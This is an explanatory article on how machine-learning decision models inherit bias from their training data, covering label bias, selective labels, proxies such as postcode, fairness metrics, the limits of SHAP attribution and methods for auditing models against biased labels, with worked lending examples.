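# Removing Bias That a Model Has Inherited from Its Training Data

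## How discrimination enters a model through its training data

A machine-learning model can inherit bias from its training data. If a bank, an employer or a court treated one group of people worse for years, its records reflect that treatment, and a model trained on them will usually repeat the pattern. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the model is never given anyone's race or sex. Methods for removing inherited bias, known as "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", range from correcting old records to adjusting the decisions of a finished model. Which methods can work depends on what is wrong with the data, since several different faults can lead a model to favour one group.

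### Features, labels and training

Most models that help make decisions about people are trained by supervised learning. The developer starts with a table of past cases, with one person per row. Most of the columns hold features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as income, past debts or blood pressure. One column holds the label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "repaid" or "hired". A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its predictions differ as little as possible, on average, from the labels. The trained model takes the features of a new person, who has no label yet, and produces a score. A threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, a lender might approve everyone who scores above 0.7.

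Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan work out where this process leads in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. Write X for the features and Y for a label that is either 1 or 0. Among all possible scores, the one with the smallest average squared error is

r(x) = E[Y | X = x]

which is the average label among people whose features are x. For each combination of features, it gives the share of people in the data who had a positive label. Real models only approximate it, because no table holds enough people for every combination, but it is what training aims at.

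The formula also shows why the model repeats a skewed label. Suppose past managers hired 60% of men with certain qualifications and 40% of women with the same ones, and the features allow the model to tell men from women. The scores that minimise error are then 0.6 for the men and 0.4 for the women. A model that gave everyone 0.5 would have an average squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.24, so it would be worse by the developer's own measure. More data of the same kind would only bring the scores closer to 0.6 and 0.4. Testing on records held back from the same table would not expose the problem either, because those records have the same skew.

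### Protected attributes, proxies, outcomes and labels

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or the developer forbids discrimination. A proxy is an input feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a person's protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through many small clues together.

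The true outcome is what the developer wants to predict, such as whether a person would repay a loan or how ill a patient is. The data instead contain a recorded label, such as a loan officer's past approval or the cost of a patient's care.

Writers on the subject often use "proxy" both for an input that carries information about a group and for a target that the developer has substituted for another target. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) uses it in the first sense, and its typical case is a credit model that uses zip code as a proxy for race. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, uses it in the second sense, for health-care cost standing in for health-care need. That substitution led a widely used hospital algorithm to favour White patients, and deleting inputs does not correct it. Using "proxy" only for features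 and calling cost a "recorded label" avoids the confusion.

### Five faults in the data

**Label bias** is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the true outcome that is worse for one group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending. No one can record every offence, so the data contain arrests instead. If two groups both reoffend at a rate of 30%, but police arrest 40% of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other, the data will show reoffending rates of 12% and 24%. A model trained on these data will rate the second group as twice as likely to reoffend.

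**Selective labels** are outcomes that are visible only for people who received a favourable decision. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose officers approved or refused each application. If the officers had approved someone the model would have refused, repayment records showed which had been right. But there was no loan to check when the officers had refused someone the model would have approved. Such data misleads even if every label is correct, because the people with labels are not a representative sample of applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms in which tests on approved applicants misstated accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

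**Under-representation** means that the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to learn its patterns. The standard example, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study. *Gender Shades* found that commercial face classifiers were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. How much under-representation matters in other settings is in some doubt. Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven data sets, then tested the models on unaltered data. The models discriminated less than the literature had led the researchers to expect, and label bias combined with proxies did far more damage.

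**Features measured less accurately for one group** cause errors even when every label is right. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, compared five fingertip oxygen meters with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. The meters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, on darker skin than on lighter skin. When blood oxygen was low (92% or less), the meters showed a reassuring value above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the device. A model that took these readings as inputs would overlook ill patients with darker skin more often. Measurement error can also be noise with no consistent direction. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimated that credit scores are about twice as noisy for minority borrowers in the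 United States. They traced this mainly to the underlying credit reports, and more advanced models trained on the same reports showed the same gap.

The remaining case is **a real difference in outcomes caused by past injustice**. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans had a debt or bill at least 90 days overdue on their credit report. Income and wealth explained at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups, while the place where people grew up accounted for more than half of the differences between hometowns. It is harder to say how much of this goes back to specific historical wrongs. The study suggests, as a hypothesis, that events such as the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded for formerly enslaved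 people, could shape financial behaviour for generations.

### When the data are accurate and the world was unjust

Better record-keeping would reduce the other four faults, but not a real difference between groups. If someone rechecked every overdue bill in the credit files and found the entries correct, the gap would remain, and changing the labels to close it would make them less accurate.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes two biases that can affect hiring data. Measurement bias occurs when CVs and test scores understate the abilities of one group. "Life's bias" occurs when unequal schools and family incomes turn equal potential at birth into unequal abilities. Earlier work by Friedler and colleagues had asked developers to choose between two assumptions, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal". Hertweck and colleagues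 point out that the second is ambiguous, since it can refer to potential at birth or to ability at the time of hiring. A developer who believes that two groups are born with equal potential, but are no longer equally able to do a job when they apply for it, cannot defend equal hiring rates as the correction of a measurement.

There may be other defences. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) takes up an argument from political philosophy that statistical facts often reflect how people choose to act, so a society that produced a gap cannot simply treat it as given when justifying a policy. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), a practical guide, accordingly allows a developer to assume equal rates even when the data show otherwise, if the declared objective is to make up for past injustice. Adopting that objective is a decision about what the model is for. However, Hertweck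 and colleagues use counterexamples to argue that a gap's unjust origins are not always a sufficient reason to equalise decisions.

In 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced guidelines with a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which an employer may face liability if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. An employer that hires 50% of the applicants from one group and 30% from another has a ratio of 0.6, which is below the threshold even if its records are accurate.

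Training data rarely shows whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. If one group's arrest rate is 12% and another's is 24%, the gap could come from uneven policing or from a real difference in behaviour. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, so telling the two apart requires outside evidence or added assumptions.

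### Three measures of fairness

Let A be the protected attribute, with groups a and b. Let Y = 1 mean that a person truly qualifies (for example, would repay a loan), and let Ŷ = 1 mean a favourable decision.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires equal rates of favourable decisions among those who truly qualify:

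P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and, in addition, equal rates of favourable decisions among those who do not qualify:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the second and third measures in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the share of people who qualify, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

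Their measures have a serious weakness of their own when bias is inherited, because they require Y. A developer who has only recorded labels will use those instead, and may end up certifying that the model agrees equally well with biased records in both groups. With selective labels, Y is missing for everyone who was refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity avoids this problem because it can be computed from the decisions alone.

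The measures generally conflict when groups differ in their true rates. Let p be the share of a group that qualifies, t the share of qualified people whom the model accepts, and f the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The group's overall acceptance rate is then

t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

Equalized odds requires a model to accept the same share of qualified people, t, in both groups, and the same share of unqualified people, f. The groups' acceptance rates then differ by (t − f) times the difference in p, the share of each group that qualifies. This is zero only if the groups qualify at the same rate or if t = f, in which case the model's decisions don't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. Suppose 80% of group a and 60% of group b qualify, and the model accepts 90% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each. It accepts 76% of group a and 62%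 of group b. Equal opportunity requires only t to be equal, so it is compatible with demographic parity here, but to bring group b up to 76%, the model would have to accept 55% of its unqualified members, compared with 20% in group a.

Decisions based on each person's own risk can violate all three. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) models diabetes screening in the United States, where a test is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5%. Applying that threshold to everyone means screening 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients, and missing fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes and 1.7% of White patients with diabetes. Equal screening rates would require thresholds of roughly 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients, which would deny useful tests to some Asian patients and give unnecessary ones to some White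 patients. Whether that trade-off is good depends on what the decision distributes and who bears the errors, which is why *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the choice of measure as normative.

### Where a developer can intervene

There are five points at which a developer can act. The first three are data-side interventions, which take place before training:

- **Labels:** obtain a better measure of the true outcome, predict a different outcome, or change individual labels.
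- **Data:** collect more examples, or give some of the existing ones more weight.
- **Inputs:** remove or transform features so that they reveal less about the protected attribute.
- **Training:** add a fairness requirement to the objective that the algorithm minimises. This is a training-side intervention.
- **Finished model:** leave the model alone and change how its scores become decisions, often with a separate threshold for each group.

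Much of the technical literature sorts the same options into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, which differ in the access they require. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor may have neither the training data nor the means to retrain, so adjusting the finished model is often its only option. *Classification* describes the usual objection to post-processing, which is that separate thresholds make explicit use of each person's group.

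## Why removing the postcode does not remove the discrimination

When a lending model relies on postcode, deleting that column and retraining usually narrows the gap between groups by less than the developer hoped, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Deletion also leaves any bias in the labels, so the model can still give wrong scores with every proxy removed.

### A lending example

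Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 600 people in each group would repay a loan. The loan officers approved all 600 in group A but only 400 in group B, and they refused everyone who would not repay. The recorded label is the officer's decision, so 60% of group A and 40% of group B are labelled as good applicants, and the whole 20-point difference is label bias.

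The lender trains a model on these labels and withholds each person's group. The model's two inputs are postcode and school, and each has one value typical of group A and one typical of group B. In both groups, 80% of people live in the postcode typical of their group and 80% went to the school typical of it. Within a group, postcode and school are unrelated to each other and to whether a person would repay.

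The best score for any combination of inputs is the share of people with that combination whom the officers approved. For 680 people, both inputs are typical of group A, though 640 of them belong to A and 40 to B. The officers approved 60% of those from A and 40% of those from B, so the model gives all 680 a score of 58.8%. Another 680 people have both inputs typical of group B and score 41.2%. The other 640 have one input typical of each group and score 50%. On average, group A scores 55.3% and group B 44.7%, a gap of 10.6 points.

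If the lender deletes postcode, people from a school typical of group A score 56% and everyone else scores 44%. The average gap between the groups is still 7.2 points. If the lender deletes school as well, the model has no information to tell applicants apart and gives everyone 50%.

| Inputs | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
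| Postcode and school | 55.3% | 44.7% | 10.6 points |
| School only | 53.6% | 46.4% | 7.2 points |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | none |
| *True repayment rate* | *60%* | *60%* | *none* |

Deleting both inputs closes the gap, but the score is now 10 points too low for everyone. The officers wrongly refused 200 people in group B, and the model has spread that error over all 2,000 applicants.

Removing the postcode can narrow the gap in approvals even less than the gap in scores. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 55%. If the model uses both postcode and school, the lender approves 64% of group A and 4% of group B. If it uses only school, the lender approves 80% and 20%, so the gap is 60 percentage points in both cases. If it uses neither, the lender approves nobody, although 60% of the applicants would repay.

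### Redundant encoding

The overlap between postcode and school is an example of redundant encoding, in which several inputs reveal the same protected attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) pointed out that such encodings can lead to discrimination even if nobody has noticed them. Hardt and colleagues argued that "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes, is ineffective because of redundant encoding.

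The amount of redundancy varies, and it can be very high in free text. In applications to a master's programme, a model working from numerical summaries of the documents could tell a random woman from a random man 99.6% of the time, and 81.3% of the time after researchers had disguised names, pronouns and other cues. But *How Costly is Noise?* cites earlier research finding that the variables in typical credit-scoring models do not serve as proxies for race. A developer can measure the redundancy in a dataset by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the inputs.

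### How much of the gap a model inherits

The figures in the lending example follow from a general rule. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a version of this rule for experiments that change only the gender cues in an application. The same algebra applies to the average scores of two groups.

Let Y be the true outcome, and let the recorded label be Y plus an error. The average error is u in group A and v in group B. Let q(x) be the share of group A among people with inputs x. If the error depends only on a person's group, the best score for inputs x is

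E[recorded label | x] = E[Y | x] + u × q(x) + v × (1 − q(x))

Averaging this over each group and subtracting gives

gap in scores = gap from true outcomes + (u − v) × (average q in group A − average q in group B)

The first term is the gap the model would show if the lender had trained it on true outcomes. The second is the inherited gap, which equals the label gap, u − v, times a number that measures how well the inputs separate the groups. That number ranges from 0, if the inputs reveal nothing about group, to 1, if they identify it perfectly.

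In the lending example, u is 0 and v is −0.20, so the label gap is 0.20. With both inputs, the average of q is 0.765 in group A and 0.235 in group B, so the separation is 0.529 and the inherited gap is 0.20 × 0.529, or 10.6 points. With school only, the separation is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 and the inherited gap is 7.2 points. The first term is zero because neither input is related to repayment.

A third input of the same kind would raise the inherited gap to 13.2 points, and deleting any one of the three would bring it back only to 10.6. The more redundant the inputs are, the less each deletion reduces the gap. Correcting labels reduces the other factor, the label gap. If the lender found and corrected half of the 200 wrongful refusals, the label gap would fall to 10 points and the inherited gap to 5.3, with postcode and school both still in the model.

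The rule holds only if the error depends on group alone. It would fail if, for example, the officers had been harsher on group B applicants from some postcodes than from others. The model could then learn which postcodes those were, and the separation between groups would no longer determine the gap.

### A good sign that the model treats as a bad one

Biased labels can also distort what a model learns from a legitimate input. Suppose the lender has deleted postcode and school, but the model still sees whether an applicant belongs to a community savings club. Half of group B belongs to one and nobody in group A does. Club members repay at a rate of 70% and the rest of group B at 50%, so the rate for group B as a whole is still 60%. Of the 1,500 applicants who aren't members, 850 would repay, or 56.7%, so members are about 13 percentage points more likely to repay than non-members.

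As before, the officers approved two thirds of the creditworthy people in group B, so they approved 46.7% of club members and 51.1% of everyone else. A model trained on these labels will score members about 4 points lower than other applicants, when it should score them 13 points higher.

If the lender has money for 500 loans, a model trained on true outcomes would give them all to club members, and 350 would repay. The model trained on the officers' decisions would give members none, and about 283 borrowers would repay. Deleting the membership column would leave the lender choosing at random, and 300 would repay. Dropping the feature helps in this case, but 50 fewer loans are repaid than with the model trained on true outcomes.

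Withholding the group is part of the cause. A model that knew each applicant's group would compare club members with other people in group B, of whom the officers approved only 33.3%, and would learn that membership is a good sign. Without the group, it compares them with a pool made up mostly of group A, whom the officers treated better. Isley and colleagues warn that the same effect can occur in admissions. If women do more public service, labels biased against women can teach a model to give public service too little weight. The example also breaks the assumption behind the rule for inherited gaps. Because more of the club members are creditworthy, the officers had more creditworthy people to refuse among them, and the labels understate repayment by 23 points for members and by 17 for the rest of group B. The rule predicts equal average scores for the two groups, but group A's average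 is 2.2 points higher.

Leaving group membership out of a model can cause errors in real lending too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that the company's risk estimates did not match actual default rates within some groups. A model that included race and gender corrected the mismatch, but US fair lending law would not allow a lender to use it.

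### What feature attribution computes

Developers often discover through feature attribution that a model relies on postcode. The standard method, SHAP, starts from the average score and introduces a person's features one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected score when that feature is introduced, taken over every possible order of the features.

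An applicant whose postcode and school are both typical of group B scores 41.2% under the model, 8.8 points below the average of 50%. Adding postcode first lowers the expected score by 6 points to 44%, and adding school then lowers it by another 2.8. In the opposite order, school lowers it by 6 points and postcode by 2.8. Averaged over the two orders, each feature has a SHAP value of −4.4 points, and the two add up to the full 8.8. If the lender deletes postcode and retrains, the applicant's SHAP value for school goes from −4.4 to −6 points, because the model now uses school to make part of the deduction it previously based on postcode.

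This sharing is a general result of correlation. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that in a linear model with independent inputs, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature. When the inputs are correlated, it also depends on the other features.

The division of credit can also change from one training run to the next. If two inputs contain nearly the same information, one run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such correlated features can describe each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair in order, all at once. If an audit covers a single model, and zip code and income are strongly correlated and about equally important, the random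 seed used in training determines which one SHAP ranks higher, and either result is about equally likely. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

The ranking of two correlated features is close to random only when their importance is similar. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, a difference of about a fifth between the two features' effects was enough to stop the ranking from reversing when the correlation was 0.5 or 0.7. The evidence at 0.9 is inconsistent, because with the same difference the ranking reversed 48% of the time in one simulation and never in another. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1%, and reporting features as tied if they are still too close to separate.

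SHAP has a more basic limit that averaging doesn't fix. SHAP values are calculated from the model and people's features, without using the true outcome. If only 40% of group B would in fact repay, and the officers had judged every applicant correctly, the labels would have the same pattern as before, training would produce the same model, and every SHAP value would be identical. A lender therefore can't use attribution to determine whether the officers' decisions were biased or correct.

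Dividing a measured gap in scores among the model's inputs can show which ones drive it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) quotes a 2020 paper by Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, that recommends this method. In the lending example, postcode adds an average of 2.6 points to group A's scores and takes 2.6 from group B's. It accounts for 5.3 points of the 10.6-point gap, and school accounts for the rest. These figures describe the current model and do not predict the effect of retraining. Retraining without postcode leaves a gap of 7.2 points, not the 5.3 that subtracting postcode's share would suggest.

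Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used a related technique in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*. They set a neural network's weight on each feature to zero and recorded how the gap between groups changed. In some cases, proxies contributed more to the gap than the protected attribute did.

### Attribution as a fairness audit

An auditor cannot clear a model of discrimination by showing that the protected attribute has little or no measured influence. Often the developer has excluded the attribute from the inputs, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that SHAP then gives it no value. Even when the attribute is included, its coefficient can be zero while the scores still depend on it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives an example in which the protected attribute is the square of another feature, and a linear model uses only that other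 feature.

The same thing happens with real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks and tests it on the Adult data set, US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, far below the four-fifths threshold. The tool trains its own network, so the figures may differ for another model built on the same data.

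Averages over a whole data set can also hide problems. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews work on US mortgage applications in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a great deal among applications for large loans. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that the size of the attributions also failed to identify which individual hiring decisions bias had changed. The paper's method separates proxies from qualifications and checks whether a decision changes when only the proxies do.

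Some evidence supports attribution. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes an analysis in which SHAP values for the biased features were larger when disparities were larger, and both fell after the researchers reweighted the data. A large value is therefore a reason to investigate, though a small one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Explanations of a model's predictions can also fail to reveal bias that works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which is a proxy for gender when it is a women's college. Charts of each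 feature's influence helped people notice the bias when gender was visible, but not when the bias worked through the university. In both settings, the charts made people more likely to accept the biased predictions. In the university setting, telling participants about the bias and about the link between university and gender helped them recognise the unfairness and led them to make more favourable predictions for women.

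### Detecting and removing proxies

Lenders commonly screen inputs before training. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes how institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists without clear guidance from regulators on which variables belong on which list. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test based on how many times more common a value is inside a group than outside it. Setting a cutoff for this ratio applies the same standard to large and small groups, whereas a fixed rule such as "flag any value for which 95% of people belong to the group" would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

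In the lending example, the postcode typical of group B is four times as common in B as in A, and so is the school typical of B. Having both is sixteen times as common. A lender that flagged single features with a ratio above 10 would therefore flag neither the postcode nor the school. It would flag savings club membership, which occurs only in group B, even though this is the only input that helps to predict repayment.

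Looking inside the trained model gives a more precise answer. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a model uses a proxy when the result of some part of its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result affects the decision. They measure association on a scale from 0 to 1, and influence as the probability that a decision changes when one person's result is replaced with another's.

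The first condition applies to the result of a calculation, not to the raw input. A bank that favours a set of suburban zip codes with no overall racial pattern therefore has no proxy use, even though zip codes affect its decisions and could reveal race. Examining the parts of a model also exposes disguised discrimination. A bank could favour mainly white zip codes, then offset the racial imbalance in its lending decisions by offering loans to other people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The part of the model that sorts zip codes would still be associated with race, even though the bank's decisions as a whole would not be.

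The detection algorithm checks every sub-expression in the model, such as a branch of a decision tree, against thresholds for association and influence. A person then decides which of the flagged uses are acceptable. For example, joblessness may be associated with gender but also be a legitimate consideration in lending. To repair an unacceptable use, the algorithm replaces a nearby part of the model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

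Datta and colleagues tried this on the Adult data after deleting gender. The first question in the resulting decision tree was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that question but replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. This reduced the influence of relationship status to an acceptable level and weakened the association between gender and the tree's output.

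Checking every sub-expression is too slow for many real models. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a faster method for linear regression, where a proxy can consist of any fraction of each term. The method measures association by the squared correlation between the proxy and the protected attribute. In the lending example this is 0.36 for postcode, 0.36 for school and 0.53 for the two together, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch only the combination. These values equal the separation in the rule for inherited gaps, because both measure how much of the variation in group membership the inputs account for.

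A simpler test would change only a person's protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, show why this test is unreliable. In their version of a German credit data set, no woman who was single had applied for a car loan, so anyone who was single and buying a car was a man. When one fact implies another like this, two models can make the same decision about every real person, yet one can pass the test and the other fail because they differ on people who do not exist. Sonna and Grastien would also count a decision as biased if every sufficient explanation for it either mentions the protected attribute or applies to only one group.

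The 2017 method for detecting proxy use requires access to the model's internals and to data on the protected attribute. It can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong effect, and it assumes that the data set accurately represents the population.

Even a perfect repair of proxy use would leave the labels unchanged. In the lending example, it would replace the part of the model that uses postcode and school with a constant, and everyone would score 50%. The person who decides which uses are acceptable would have to decide whether the model may use savings club membership. Rejecting that use would discard the best available sign of repayment. If the person reasonably accepted it because membership predicts repayment, the model would still give club members lower scores because of their membership.

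## Finding which fault the data have

Each fault in the data needs a different repair, so a developer should find out which one is responsible before changing the model. The developer should start with the labels, because nearly every other test relies on them, and a test that uses biased labels can pass a discriminatory model or fail a fair one. Checking the labels means writing down how each one came about and then comparing them with a better measure of the true outcome. The developer should then test how well the inputs separate the groups and decide which fault accounts for most of the gap.

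### How each label came about

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, recommend writing down the true outcome, which they call the ideal target, next to the recorded label, which they call the actual target. In their worked example, a health-care organisation uses a "risk engine" to choose patients for extra help. The team that uses it wants to find patients whose health is likely to get worse, and the head of the team believes that it predicts risk. It actually predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year, a fact disclosed only in the developer's promotional materials.

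Accuracy checks would not expose the mismatch, because such a model can predict costs well for both Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that no basic check can detect a wrong target, so a person has to state the ideal target and test the model against it. In their experience advising dozens of organisations, a wrong target was a far more common cause of bias than unrepresentative data.

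The lender in the earlier example would write down repayment and the officer's approval. It should also note who made the decisions, under which rules, and whether the officers could see or guess an applicant's group. If the lender used repayment as the label instead of approval, its notes would show that refused applicants have no label, which is enough to identify selective labels. Label bias takes more evidence to establish, because officers who had the chance to discriminate may still have judged everyone correctly.

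### Testing a model on biased labels

Suppose the lender has a classifier that approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 10% of other applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. An auditor who has only the officers' decisions will get the right figures for group A, where the officers made no mistakes. In group B, 200 of the 600 creditworthy people have the wrong label.

If the officers chose those 200 at random, the classifier approves 180 of them. It also approves 360 of the 400 people with a positive label, so its measured true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom it approves, is still 90%. It approves 220 of the 600 people with a negative label, which includes those 180 and 40 of the 400 who would not repay. Its measured false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it approves, is therefore 37%, while the true rate is 10%.

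An auditor would conclude that the classifier is much too lenient towards group B. Closing the apparent gap would mean refusing more people in that group, even though 180 of the 220 apparent mistakes are people who would repay.

The true positive rate comes out right only because the officers' errors were random. They may instead have refused people with weaker-looking applications, whom the classifier is also more likely to refuse. The measured rates for group B then depend on how far the two sets of refusals overlap:

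| Creditworthy people whom the officers refused | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 90% | 37% |
| All 60 whom the classifier refuses, and 140 others | 100% | 30% |
| 200 whom the classifier approves | 85% | 40% |
| *True rates* | *90%* | *10%* |

Biased labels can also hide discrimination completely. Suppose a different model approves 90% of the creditworthy people whom the officers approved in each group, but only 30% of the creditworthy people whom they refused. Its measured true positive rate is 90% in both groups, but its actual rate in group B is 420 out of 600, or 70%. A model trained on the officers' decisions could easily behave this way, because it learns whatever led them to refuse people.

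An experiment with images produced the same kind of false reassurance. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the correct outlines in some of the pictures of women. When they raised the share of altered pictures from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. The researchers call this the "biased ruler effect".

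### How much label bias would change the result

An auditor who can't correct the labels can still calculate how wrong they would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) gives limits on a model's true error rates that hold regardless of which people are mislabeled. The simplest version assumes that every positive label is correct and that only one group has positives mislabeled as negatives, as in the lending example.

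Let m be the share of group B that has a positive label and the model's approval, and let k be the share that has a positive label but not the model's approval. Let h be the share that qualifies but has a negative label. The true positive rate must then lie between

m / (m + k + h) and (m + h) / (m + k + h)

The lower limit applies if the model refuses all the hidden qualified people, and the upper limit if it approves them all. For the lender's classifier, when the officers' errors are random, m is 0.36, k is 0.04 and h is 0.20. An auditor who knew how many people the officers had wrongly refused, but not which ones, could only place the true positive rate between 60% and 93%. Even if h were 0.05, or 50 people, the range would be 80% to 91%. The auditor could not rule out a 10-point gap between the groups, even though the measured gap was zero.

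The range narrows if the auditor can make assumptions about who the hidden people are. If they are a random sample of the qualified people in their group, the measured true positive rate is correct. If the model approves them less often than it approves people with positive labels, the actual rate is lower than the measured one. Fogliato and colleagues expect the second case to be more common.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that the tool was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Both sides measured reoffending by arrests. The researchers asked what would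 follow if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test if as few as 20 white reoffenders, all at one score level, had escaped arrest. It would take 30 if no more than 10% of white reoffenders at any score level had escaped arrest. If black and white defendants in fact reoffended equally often, the difference in their error rates would in most scenarios be larger than ProPublica had measured. Some commentators had argued that this difference was merely a by-product of different reoffending rates.

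Label bias could also make a calibrated tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool that seemed to overestimate the risk posed by white offenders in sentencing data from Pennsylvania. The discrepancy could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

These are worst cases, in which the hidden reoffenders have the scores that change the result most. Outside evidence can help an auditor decide how much label bias is plausible. For drug crimes, surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor. A sensitivity analysis of drug arrests should therefore allow for more hidden cases than one of violent crime. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops a causal form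 of sensitivity analysis that covers selective labels as well as biased ones.

### Comparing the labels with a better measure

If the data already contain another measure of the true outcome, a developer can check whether people with the same score have the same average result on that measure in both groups. The hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, but Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

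*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that what such a comparison can prove depends on how the second measure relates to the true outcome. Suppose the second measure is a consequence of the true outcome, and neither a person's group nor the model's inputs affect it except through that outcome. If people with the same score then differ by group on the second measure, they must also differ by group on the true outcome. Finding no difference proves less, because the second measure may be too noisy to show a real one.

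The logic reverses if the second measure is a cause of the true outcome, and both group and the model's inputs affect the outcome only through that cause. Finding no difference then proves that the score treats the groups alike on the true outcome, while finding a difference is inconclusive without further assumptions. For a lender, late payments elsewhere could be a consequence of being unable to repay, and spare income could be a cause of being able to repay. Because the true outcome is missing, the developer cannot use the data to establish that group and the inputs have no other effect on it, and has to rely on knowledge of how each measure arises.

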